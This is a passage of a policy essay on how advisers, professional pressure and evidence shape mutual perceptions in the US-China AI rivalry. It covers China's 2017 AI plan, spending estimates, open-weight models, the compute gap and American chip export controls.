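A president doesn't have to follow the majority of advisers and can ignore them all. In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2023) describe three views of whose traits shape policy in such a hierarchy. The first is that no one's traits predict policy, perhaps because pressures from abroad leave any government with much the same choices. The second is that the leader's traits prevail, because the leader appoints the advisers and decides who attends meetings. In 1965, for example, Lyndon Johnson excluded his vice president, Hubert Humphrey, from discussions of Vietnam after Humphrey opposed escalation. Jost and colleagues defend the third view, that advisers have stable dispositions that affect their advice and therefore the leader's decisions.

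They tested it on transcripts of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. The transcripts cover 1,894 informal meetings and all the available National Security Council records. The researchers identified more than 2,500 decisions, ranging from diplomatic cooperation to armed conflict, and used machine learning to estimate how hawkish each of 1,134 participants was from details of their lives and careers. More hawkish advisers gave more hawkish advice. Presidents were also more likely to choose conflict when hawks dominated the discussion, even after the researchers accounted for the president's own hawkishness.

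The study by Jost and colleagues is good evidence that a hawkish adviser's disposition can influence policy, and if bias contributed to that disposition, the bias could influence policy too. But the records can't show that the hawks were wrong, because the researchers estimated how willing people were to use force, not how accurately they judged Moscow. Advisers also weren't assigned to presidents at random. A president who faces a serious threat may invite more hawks and also have better reasons to use force. Jost and colleagues considered several explanations of this kind and still found an effect.

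In a 2025 chapter, the same four political scientists add that, besides giving advice, advisers can set the agenda or pressure a leader by undermining support from important constituencies. Military advisers may be especially able to apply this pressure. In a 2024 study, Jost and Kertzer found that when cabinet advisers gave conflicting information, the American public deferred heavily to those with military credentials, even on subjects unrelated to the military. If a general called a chip sale dangerous and an economist called it harmless, a president who approved the sale could therefore still lose public support.

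### What leaders notice and what agencies count

To correct a leader's impression, an adviser needs evidence that the leader will accept. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo found that leaders and intelligence agencies use different evidence to judge an adversary's intentions. Leaders rely on their existing expectations and on vivid, personal information, especially from their own meetings with the other side. Agencies concentrate on the adversary's weapons and forces, which they are organized to count. She studied British assessments of Nazi Germany and the Carter and Reagan administrations' assessments of the Soviet Union.

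Each kind of evidence has an obvious weakness in the case of AI. A president who comes home from a friendly summit may think Xi Jinping can be trusted, but Xi can easily be friendly whatever he intends. An intelligence agency can estimate how many AI servers China has bought, but the number doesn't show what they are for. If the agency treats the number as a measure of intentions, it will give too little weight to China's situation, much as readers of the Castro essays did with the writers' situation.

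Because the president and the agency make different mistakes, they could correct each other. But the president would have to read the agency's reports with an open mind, and experience in office may not ensure that. When Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon tested members of Israel's parliament, the legislators disagreed about how credible an adversary's costly signals were. Their general views on foreign policy explained the disagreement better than their military or political experience did.

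### Professional pressure in Washington

Some hawkish advice may come from career concerns rather than psychological bias. An adviser may judge China accurately but exaggerate the threat for fear of harming their career. Training in better judgment would not correct this, because the adviser's judgment is already accurate.

Cerny and Truex (2024), in *Under Pressure*, looked for this kind of exaggeration among American foreign policy professionals. They surveyed 495 of them between August and October 2023 and interviewed 55, most of whom had expertise on East Asia. The survey invitation went to 7,841 people at 102 think tanks and similar organizations, and only 6.3 percent completed it. People with a grievance may have been more likely to take part, and those most worried about their reputations less likely. Only 15 respondents worked in government at the time, although 213 had some government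 experience. Only 31 called themselves Republicans.

About 86 percent of respondents had an unfavorable opinion of China, but they disagreed about policy. The figures below come from the 273 people who answered anonymously. Cerny and Truex weighted these responses because the sample had too few Republicans.

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president should declare a new Cold War with China | 3% | 4% | 93% |
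| Without rapid action to contain China, US and allied security will be in jeopardy | 34% | 23% | 43% |
| Engagement with China was a failure in the long run | 28% | 29% | 43% |
| The US military should defend Taiwan against a Chinese invasion | 57% | 19% | 24% |
| The US should cooperate with China on shared concerns | 78% | 9% | 13% |

At the end of the survey, 108 people (21.8 percent) said that they or their colleagues had experienced social pressure to express certain views on China policy. Because the question included colleagues, the share who had felt such pressure themselves may be smaller. Of the 75 people who described what happened, 60 reported pressure to be more hawkish or critical. About a third of the least confrontational quarter of respondents reported pressure, compared with 16 percent of the most confrontational quarter.

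One respondent recalled that senior colleagues at a think tank wanted a paper to present China as more threatening than its author believed. Another mentioned China's concerns about the American military at a roundtable, and former officers treated the remark as naive. The second incident bears on attribution bias because analysts arrive at situational explanations by considering how a threat looks from Beijing. If colleagues treat this as poor judgment, a group may produce fewer situational explanations than its members could have offered separately.

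A few interviewees reported the opposite pressure. Some had to moderate their criticism of China, particularly in international organizations, and others worried that it would be seen as hostile to Asian Americans. Interviewees also recalled that hawks were the outsiders when free trade was popular. Professional pressure may therefore favor whichever view is dominant, which in 2023 was the hawkish one.

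### Do people change their answers when they give their names?

Cerny and Truex's survey included an experiment to test whether people were hiding their real views. Half the respondents read that their answers were anonymous. The other half had to type their names and read that researchers at Princeton University and the Carter Center could see their answers. If people exaggerate their hawkishness to protect their reputations, the named group should have given more hawkish answers.

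Overall, giving their names had no clear effect on respondents' views of China or on an index of their support for confrontational policies. Junior professionals, whom Cerny and Truex had expected to be the most affected, didn't respond significantly either. But among people who reported pressure, those who gave their names were more likely to call China an enemy and to favor containing it and defending Taiwan. The differences were about a quarter to half a point on a five-point scale.

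The evidence for the subgroup result is weaker than the evidence for the overall result. Cerny and Truex had not planned this comparison in advance, and it divides only 108 people between two conditions. They also asked about pressure after the experiment, so having to give a name may have affected who reported it. Some people left the survey when asked for their names, and Cerny and Truex found that those with favorable views of China were more likely to leave. They argue that this hid part of the effect, since the people who left were the most likely to have changed their answers. But these departures also made the named group more hawkish, which could produce a difference even if nobody changed an answer.

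The lack of an overall effect doesn't prove that professionals speak freely at work. Respondents gave their names only to researchers, who had promised not to publish them and whose institutions have a liberal reputation, so they had little to gain by sounding tough. A better test would compare memos written for an employer with memos that nobody else would read.

Interviewees described subtler behavior than lying. One spoke of "hawkflation" and guessed that colleagues exaggerated their hawkishness by about two points on a ten-point scale when they discussed China in general, but not when they discussed specific issues. Others said they acknowledged the Chinese threat first so that officials would listen to their moderate advice. Cerny and Truex call this "discourse mirroring" and consider it more common than misrepresentation. Hawks did not report having to talk like doves.

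A leader can't correct for exaggeration without knowing how much each adviser exaggerates, and can't tell an adviser who is really at seven from one who is at five but sounds like seven. Other advisers can't tell either, so each may conclude that colleagues are more hawkish than they really are and exaggerate in turn. Cerny and Truex suspect that something like this happens in Washington, but they did not test this by asking respondents to estimate their colleagues' views. Lin and Ralston (2026), who surveyed American experts and the public, similarly raise the possibility that the supposed consensus on China is a mirage that makes the rivalry seem inevitable.

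Interviewees also pointed out that some threats are hard to disprove. Campaigners had warned that railcars from a Chinese state company could spy on American cities. One interviewee thought this improbable but could not rule it out. Advisers who doubt that a Chinese computing cluster serves the military similarly cannot be sure that it doesn't. Colleagues may remember for years that an adviser dismissed a real threat, but hardly anyone will notice a false alarm.

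The pressure may have eased since the survey. Some interviewees already thought groupthink had peaked around 2022 or early 2023. Drezner (2026), a political scientist who writes a foreign policy newsletter, observes that Donald Trump has been reluctant to criticize China since the war with Iran began, which has disappointed the China hawks. An adviser who wants a job in this administration may have less reason to sound hawkish than one who wanted a job in 2023. In *Under Pressure*, a talk at Rutgers University in March, Truex (2026) was still presenting the 2023 survey results.

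### Advisers in Beijing

There is very little comparable evidence about Chinese advisers. Chinese leaders do take advice, and even Mao Zedong, who dominated his colleagues, routinely relied on Zhou Enlai. China Leadership Monitor describes a vigorous debate among Chinese elites after the 2008 global financial crisis. Some wanted to keep following Deng Xiaoping's advice to hide China's capabilities and bide its time, while others wanted China to show its strength. Xi later abandoned Deng's approach. This account shows that Chinese elites disagreed, but it does not show how many concealed their views or what consequences they faced for speaking.

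We can't infer what Chinese advisers believe from surveys of the Chinese public. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carter Center found in 2025 that only 17 percent of Chinese citizens saw the United States as a friend. An adviser who expresses the majority's view might share it or might find it safer to repeat.

An adviser in Beijing who seems soft on America may well risk more than one in Washington who seems soft on China, since the Chinese government punishes dissent more severely. But the experiment with names would be hard to repeat there. Chinese officials might not believe a promise of anonymity, and would then answer as cautiously as those whose names were attached. The researchers would find no difference between the two groups even if the pressure was strong.

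## How has Washington interpreted China's AI plans, spending and computing power?

China's State Council, the national cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on July 20, 2017. American officials have cited it as evidence of China's intentions ever since. Readers can check the officials' summaries against DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by a group of China specialists.

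### Did China announce a bid for dominance?

That November, Eric Schmidt described the plan at a conference on AI and security. Schmidt was executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and also chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon. His summary, which *Google Exec* (2017) reported, went further than the plan for two of the three target years:

| Year | Goal in the plan | Schmidt's summary |
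|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Technology and applications in step with advanced levels worldwide | "they will have caught up" |
| 2025 | Some technologies and applications at a world-leading level | "they will be better than us" |
| 2030 | World-leading levels overall, with China "the world's primary AI innovation center" | "they will dominate the industries of AI" |

Schmidt told the audience that the Chinese government had said this itself. But for 2025 he left out the word "some", which turned a goal of leading in certain technologies into one of leading overall. He was closer on 2030, since the world's main center of innovation would rank first, but a country can be first without dominating if others can still compete with it.

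Other Americans made the claim stronger. The Washington Examiner's *Google*, an article about the same talk, turned Schmidt's warning into one about the Chinese military's plans. In April 2021 Lieutenant General Michael Groen, who ran the Pentagon's AI center, told reporters that China's "declared intent" was global dominance in AI by 2030, according to Seapower magazine (2021). The nearest wording in the plan is a goal of "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology", a stock phrase of communist economic planning. The National Security Commission on AI, which Schmidt chaired, was more accurate the same year, writing that China hoped to take the lead in AI from the United States within ten years.

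Some of the exaggeration may have been meant to win more federal money for AI. Fortune (2020) suggested that Schmidt, who had invested in AI companies, and some politicians were stoking fear of China for this purpose. If so, their exaggeration was closer to the exaggerated hawkishness of some Washington professionals than to a psychological bias.

Beijing presented its AI development plan as a development policy. Wang Zhigang, then vice minister of science and technology, told the state news agency that it would help make China a global leader in science and technology (Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017)). The State Council gave both situational and dispositional reasons for the plan. It wrote that the major developed countries were already treating AI as a way to gain competitiveness and protect their security, and that China faced slower growth and an aging population.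 It also wanted a first-mover advantage, stronger national defense and better tools for maintaining "social stability", including ways to detect changes in public psychology. Readers who already believe that China is frightened, or that it is ambitious, can find support for either view in the plan.

Even the plan's translators disagreed about how to read it. In Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Rogier Creemers compares the plan to a wish list for Santa and thinks some phrases were included only to soothe rival bureaucracies. He considers it a mistake to see the plan as merely a ploy for world domination, but also a mistake to dismiss it as paperwork, because Beijing would spend real money on it. In the same brief, Elsa Kania takes the plan's ambition more seriously. She thinks China might surpass the United States and expects the Chinese military to draw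 on civilian advances.

Schmidt's forecast for 2020 was wrong. In 2021 Robert Work, the commission's vice chairman, said China was not ahead and might catch up in five to ten years. The forecast for 2025 was also wrong if "better than us" meant better overall, since American companies still had the most capable language models at the start of 2026. But China probably met its own, narrower goal for 2025. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that by the spring of 2026, two Chinese video generators were outperforming those of OpenAI and Google.

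People who dismissed the plan altogether made a worse forecast than Schmidt did. CNAS's *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017) reports that some in the American military and Silicon Valley scoffed at it, relying on a cliché about Chinese industry and science. They underestimated China's ability, whereas Groen overstated the country's declared aims. An official can easily make both mistakes by thinking that China wants to dominate AI but can't.

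### How much was China spending?

In July 2018 Lieutenant General VeraLinn Jamieson of the US Air Force estimated that China had spent $12 billion on AI systems in 2017 and would spend at least $70 billion in 2020. She did not publish her method. She also did not say that the money would come from the government or go to research, but commentators often said so. One newspaper article compared the $70 billion with the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research, as if both were government budgets.

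In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, Acharya and Arnold (2019) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used public records for 2018 to estimate how much the Chinese government was spending on AI research and development. The finance ministry reported total research spending but did not separate out AI, so they estimated AI's share from samples. For basic research, they searched the grants of China's main science foundation and found that AI made up 1 to 3 percent. For applied research and development, they read descriptions of 594 projects in official calls for proposals. Of these, 22 clearly involved AI, and 85 did under a broad definition that included robots and "smart" systems. After accounting for the projects' funding, they put AI's share at 3 to 10 percent.

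Military research was much harder to estimate. The ministry left 308.8 billion yuan of science spending unexplained. For their upper limit, Acharya and Arnold assumed that all of it was military, that 60 percent went to research and development, and that AI's share was up to 10 percent, much as in civilian programs. Their results, in billions of dollars, were:

| Type of research | Low estimate | High estimate | Certainty |
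|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian basic research | 0.09 | 0.29 | Low to moderate |
| Civilian applied research and development | 1.6 | 5.4 | Low |
| Military research and development | 0.3 | 2.7 | Very low |
| Total | 2.0 | 8.4 | Very low |

They were more confident that the Chinese government was not spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI research. The American government planned to spend about $5 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, which was within the range of their estimates for the Chinese government. Jamieson's figure could still have been right for China as a whole, including private companies, but it was not evidence that Beijing was outspending Washington many times over.

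China's "guidance funds", through which governments invest in companies alongside private money, were another source of inflated figures. Acharya and Arnold found 48 funds that might invest in AI, with announced targets totaling $628 billion. Chinese guidance funds overall had raised at most a third of their targets, and at that rate the 48 funds would have raised no more than $209 billion. If they invested a fifth of this each year, an unusually fast pace, they would spend about $40 billion annually. But they invested in many technologies besides AI, so Acharya and Arnold put the AI portion at $2 billion to $8 billion a year, little of which would pay for research. An analyst who treated the announced targets as annual AI spending would have overstated it by a factor of at least 78.

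The estimate could also reassure readers too much. MIT Technology Review inferred from it that most Chinese AI money went to civilian research and that the United States might be spending more on military AI. That inference relied on the least certain line in the table, where Acharya and Arnold had assumed that China's armed forces gave AI about the same priority as civilian agencies did. In 2021 another study from the same Georgetown center examined more than 18,300 public contracts of the Chinese armed forces. According to the South China Morning Post, it found that they could be spending at least as much on AI as the American military.

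These figures are now out of date, and government research budgets have become small compared with what companies spend on data centers. By Graylin's count, American technology firms have committed more than $800 billion a year to AI investment for 2025 to 2027, and he describes China's build-out as a fraction of that. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the capital cost so far of one of China's largest AI data centers at $6.4 billion. That is about as much as the Chinese government may have spent on all AI research in 2018, although buildings and chips are a different kind of spending from research. Budgets also don't show how much computing power the money bought, so estimates based on chips are a better guide to what China can do.

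### Is China racing to artificial general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can do any mental task a person can. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to race to acquire AGI. Jacob Helberg, one of its members, told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI too. Critics objected that the commission had offered little evidence of this.

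Officials kept describing AI as a race after the argument had ended. In June 2026, Brookings collected examples from the Trump administration. Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, said that the United States could not lose the "AI arms race", while President Trump said that it was leading China by a lot. Together, the statements suggest that Washington does not feel safe despite being ahead.

Chinese AI policy since 2024 has mostly aimed to spread the use of AI. In August 2025 the State Council launched its AI Plus initiative, which aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and intelligent devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The Communist Party's proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, called for fully carrying out AI Plus and seizing the commanding heights of AI's industrial applications. This language is competitive, but it is more about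 using AI in factories and services than about building AI that outthinks people. In the Brookings discussion, Kyle Chan described Chinese leaders as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", which fits this emphasis.

Some Chinese companies do aim to build AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called it the company's foremost objective, and DeepSeek's founder has described it as his laboratory's purpose. Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, reports that a Chinese AI expert told a meeting in Tokyo that the largest firms were pursuing AGI, but that it was not driving the Party's policy or the investments of most entrepreneurs and local governments. This is weak evidence of what the Party wants, because it comes from one unnamed academic speaking to foreigners, and Beijing would benefit if Americans believed it.

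A government's sacrifices are usually better evidence of its goals than its statements. Graylin notes that after Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing required Chinese companies to get approval before buying it, and that according to the American commerce secretary, none had been sold. A government that thought AGI was close and the winner would take everything would probably have let its laboratories buy as many as they could. Beijing seems to have put the growth of its own chip industry first. It could still be pursuing AGI more slowly, by first securing a supply of chips that Washington can't cut off.

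In the Brookings discussion, R. David Edelman thought that Americans mostly talk about a race to justify policies they already favor, but that the race is "more baked into the dynamic in China". If he is right, American claims about a race are less reliable as evidence of Chinese aims, though China is no less competitive. Graylin adds that the loudest believers in a decisive AGI advantage are laboratories and investors who want lighter regulation and more public money.

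Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the competition has no single finish line. The United States and China compete over the best models, computing power, worldwide adoption, and the use of AI in robots and factories, and each could lead in some of these. Despite rejecting the race metaphor, Kahl supports controls on chip sales to China, warning that powerful American chips could help Chinese companies spread cheaper technology around the world.

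Graylin goes further and describes the rivalry as a Stag Hunt, the game Jervis used for the security dilemma. In Graylin's version, the stag is superintelligence, which the United States is chasing alone, while China is catching hares by putting AI to practical use. A hunter who goes after a stag alone gets nothing, so the analogy assumes the point in dispute. People who favor racing think one country could build superintelligence by itself and gain a great deal. The game fits only if they are wrong, in which case the United States is spending heavily on an advantage that its rivals will soon copy.

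The claim that China is racing to AGI is therefore partly right about some of its companies but poorly supported as a description of government policy. That policy could quickly shift towards the companies' aims. Graylin, who thinks Chinese laboratories act mainly as commercial rivals, accepts that the state can direct them when it sees a critical national interest. An American breakthrough might well persuade Beijing that AGI was such an interest. Chinese leaders would then be racing because of their situation, but American officials would probably see this as proof that they had wanted to race all along.

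### Why do Chinese companies give models away?

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory then little known outside the industry, released a model that rivaled the leading American ones at a much lower price. Graylin writes that neither government knew much about its innovations beforehand. If so, Washington had underestimated the laboratory, and Beijing is unlikely to have directed a breakthrough it did not expect.

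DeepSeek published the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training and uses to produce answers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, adapt it and run it on their own computers. Alibaba, Moonshot and other Chinese companies also release such models, while the leading American companies mostly keep their weights private and charge for access.

Graylin attributes the Chinese releases to competition, with Alibaba seeking customers for its cloud service, DeepSeek trying to attract researchers, and MiniMax, another laboratory, wanting developers to build on its models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China gave a very different explanation in a joint investigation published in November 2026. The committees' Republican chairmen called open weights a "deliberate PRC strategy" to make the world depend on China. The House Select Committee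 on China's announcement, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), accused China of trying to get American companies "addicted".

As evidence, the chairmen quote a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who wrote of combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". They also point to state funds, state shareholders and subsidized computing that help Chinese developers bear heavy losses. Even the 2017 plan listed "Open-Source and Open" among its principles, so the state very likely had something to do with the policy. But a government can encourage what companies already want to do, so an official document doesn't show why Alibaba or DeepSeek published a particular model.

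Recent changes in the companies' terms are also ambiguous. Some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and the chairmen say that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. They see this as the stage when China starts to profit from dependence. But companies would also start charging for an expensive product if they had been giving it away and losing money, whatever Beijing wanted. A plan to foster dependence also doesn't obviously explain why Beijing would restrict its best models just as foreigners are adopting them. Beijing may be more worried about giving away technology.

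The chairmen explained the behavior of American companies differently. In July, in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), they recognized that American firms might choose Chinese models for their capabilities, lower costs and flexibility. They explained the use of the models by the American firms' own reasons, but the release of the models mainly by the Chinese state's aims. This resembles the double standard in attribution experiments, although the chairmen had a practical excuse, since they could obtain documents and briefings from Airbnb and DoorDash but not from Alibaba.

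They also want the United States to do something similar, and they recommend an American open-weight initiative. In September, a committee's bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones moved forward in Congress (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)). Officials in Washington would probably describe subsidized American models as protecting users from dependence on China, but officials in Beijing could describe them in the same words that the chairmen used about Chinese models.

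Some of the chairmen's concerns don't depend on Beijing's motives. In an April letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cited security tests of Chinese models, including CrowdStrike research that linked flaws in DeepSeek's code to politically sensitive prompts. It also cited a Chinese law that compels technical assistance to the authorities. The November report adds that federal investigators found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and train their own models on them. Graylin replies that laboratories everywhere train on one another's outputs and that about half of the world's AI researchers come from China. That is a good answer to the claim that Chinese progress comes mostly from theft, but it doesn't excuse the fraudulent accounts.

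The chairmen's strongest historical argument concerns Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telephone equipment. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that the companies' equipment threatened American networks. Small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. Mark Montgomery, a security specialist who supports the report, said companies would again ignore security to save money (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Edelman, who worked on wireless policy in the White House, also sees cheap open models as a repeat of a Chinese strategy.

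Software differs from a radio mast in ways that both strengthen and weaken this comparison. Airbnb runs its versions of Alibaba's models on servers in the United States, and neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). A supplier can't switch off a copy that the customer already has. But companies can rename an open model and build it into other products, so if someone finds a hidden flaw, nobody may know where all the copies are.

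### How far behind is China?

The chairmen also warned that Americans could no longer assume Chinese models were safely six months behind. Their example was a model that the Chinese company Zhipu had released by September 2026. An American laboratory reported that the model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which an American company had withheld from general release five months earlier because it was deemed too dangerous. That five-month lag is hardly shorter than six months. The example is alarming mainly because Zhipu published the model's weights, which lets users cheaply remove its safeguards.

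Other estimates of the gap vary widely. Graylin put it at two to three months in the spring of 2026, down from more than a year. A week after the chairmen's report, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) described a gap of up to nine months. A laboratory can be close behind on one test and far behind on another, and the apparent gap shrinks when an American company delays a model, even if China makes no progress. Officials can therefore choose an estimate that supports either alarm or reassurance.

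The gap in computing power is much larger. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia was running about 105,000 newer and 8,000 older chips. The estimate combines records of Huawei's chip sales with a count of the cooling units visible in satellite photographs, because a building's cooling capacity shows roughly how much power its computers can use. The newer Huawei chip performs like about three-quarters of an Nvidia H100, a standard unit for such comparisons, so the whole site equals about 81,000 H100s.

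SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data center in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. Cottier and Bye are 90 percent confident that the Horinger figure lies between 36,000 and 141,000, which is 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2's capacity if the estimate for Colossus 2 is right. They think only two other Chinese sites are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, and they expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

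A comparison of two sites doesn't show how much computing power each country has. Kahl wrote in January that American companies controlled about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 percent. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report, cites an estimate that foreign data centers would give China the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, about 12 times the capacity of Horinger, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Satellite photographs of China don't show this rented capacity, which the American rule of November 2026 against remote access may reduce.

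China's best chance of narrowing the gap at home may be electricity, which it is adding much faster than the United States (Yew and Wen, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, 2026). But electricity helps only if China has the chips to use it. Somala and Bye, in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026), expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. In January 2026, Chinese technology leaders played down their chances of overtaking the United States, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026).

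These figures make Chinese dominance of AI by 2030 look unlikely, at least in the largest models. They are much weaker evidence of China's motives, because American controls limit how many chips it can get, and it would have less computing power than the United States whether or not its leaders wanted AGI. How China divides its scarce chips would be better evidence. A government racing to AGI would probably concentrate them in a few laboratories for enormous training runs, while one that mainly wanted AI in widespread use would spread them among carriers, cloud companies and provinces.

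## How has Beijing interpreted American chip controls and AI investment?

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines needed to make them. The rules also bound many companies outside the United States because, as the legal summary *United States Announces Export Controls* explains, almost every high-end chip has some connection to American technology. China had no equally good chips of its own. Beijing had to interpret Washington's intentions, much as Washington had tried to interpret the purpose of China's 2017 AI plan.

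### Military uses or the largest possible lead?

The Commerce Department justified the controls mainly on military grounds, saying that China was using such chips to develop weapons and speed up military planning, and also to commit human rights abuses. In April 2023 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called the controls "tailored measures" and denied that they were a "technology blockade".

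Sullivan had described a broader goal three weeks before the controls came out. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he told a technology conference that the United States used to be content with staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. He also praised the technology restrictions on Russia, saying they had shown that export controls could "impose costs on adversaries" as well as prevent harm.

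In March 2023 Xi Jinping told a group of political advisers that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. He could have cited American sources for much of this charge. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, had talked in 2021 about working with Europe to slow China's rate of innovation. *Seismic Shift*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, judged that the October 2022 controls were meant to "dramatically slow, if not freeze" what China could develop. Kevin Wolf, an American export-control lawyer interviewed in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*, called Sullivan's speech "a transformational document".

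The change was smaller than it sounds, because Washington was already protecting commercial leads before 2022. CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) describes the older policy, under which Washington blocked a sale if China was likely to use the product for military purposes or if the sale would erode an American lead in commercial technologies with possible military uses. Sullivan removed the limit on how large those leads should be.

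His reason was that a few technologies underlie almost everything else, including weapons. If he was right, the United States could not hold back China's military AI without also holding back its civilian AI. Beijing could then be correct that Washington meant to slow Chinese technology in general but wrong about why. The United States would have wanted the largest possible lead whether it was acting from fear or from a desire to dominate, so Beijing can learn little about the motive from the controls.

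Sullivan's goal of keeping as large a lead as possible gave Beijing a separate reason for pessimism, because it sets no obvious point at which Washington would relax its controls, whatever China does. If the goal were only to stop particular military uses, Washington could relax the controls once those uses stopped.

### The H20 and the summons of Nvidia

Nvidia responded to the 2022 rules with the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower chip-to-chip connections, which it could sell in China without a license. Washington restricted those in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which is much slower at the calculations needed for training but good at running finished models. Chinese companies bought it in large numbers until April 2025, when Washington required a license for it too. In July, Nvidia announced that Washington had promised to grant the licenses.

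China's commerce ministry acknowledged the reversal grudgingly, adding that suppression led nowhere and complaining about measures the United States had taken against Huawei's chips two months earlier. On July 31 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, hidden features that would let an outsider track or control the chips. Nvidia denied that any existed, and the regulator published no technical evidence of them.

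Chinese security officials had good reason to ask what was in American AI hardware. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to reveal their location, which the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would have required. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published eight days before the summons, recommended exploring the same idea. In August, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers.

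However, a chip that reports its location does not necessarily let a foreigner switch it off or use it to read data. Nvidia also had a large stock of H20s made before the bill existed. The American proposals were therefore a better reason to question future chips than to accuse the H20.

Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, also explained the concession in a way that would have put off almost any buyer. He told CNBC in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives used the same word 16 months later to condemn China's open-weight models. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Lutnick's remarks had insulted senior Chinese officials, and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

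### 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

In December 2025, a few weeks after a truce ended that autumn's exchange of export controls, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a far more powerful chip. China's foreign ministry replied blandly that it favored cooperation benefiting both countries. According to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, Washington began reviewing applications individually in January and approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

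Hardly any Nvidia H200 chips reached China at first. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). In August, Beijing loosened its own restrictions enough for ByteDance and Tencent to take deliveries. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* (Tom's Hardware) reported that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them.

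Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that by November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports (AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026)). An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the stockpile had more than seven times the computing power of Huawei's Horinger site and about half that of Colossus 2.

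On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had sold $2.4 billion of these licensed products to China in its latest quarter and was no longer shipping them. Kress did not say why. When a reporter asked for China's reaction the next day, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said only that China had already stated its position many times, according to Beijing Daily's *英伟达停止向中国供应H200芯片，外交部回应* (2026).

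### Was the suspicion reactive devaluation?

The Israeli peace-plan experiments measured reactive devaluation by changing the supposed author of a plan and nothing else. Chinese companies had been glad to buy the H20 before Washington banned it, and Beijing became suspicious once Washington offered it again. That looks like reactive devaluation, but several other things had changed between April and July 2025, including the tracking proposals. Beijing's behavior in 2026 gives some indication of which concerns mattered most:

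| Possible reason for refusing the chips | What Beijing would probably do | What it did in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of backdoors | Keep the chips out of important networks | It let several large internet companies have about 10,000 each |
| Fear of another ban | Let in some chips but avoid relying on them | It held back most of them |
| Protection for Chinese chipmakers | Keep most demand for domestic suppliers | It held back most of them |
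| Dislike of anything Washington offers | Refuse whatever the chips' merits | It loosened the restrictions in August |

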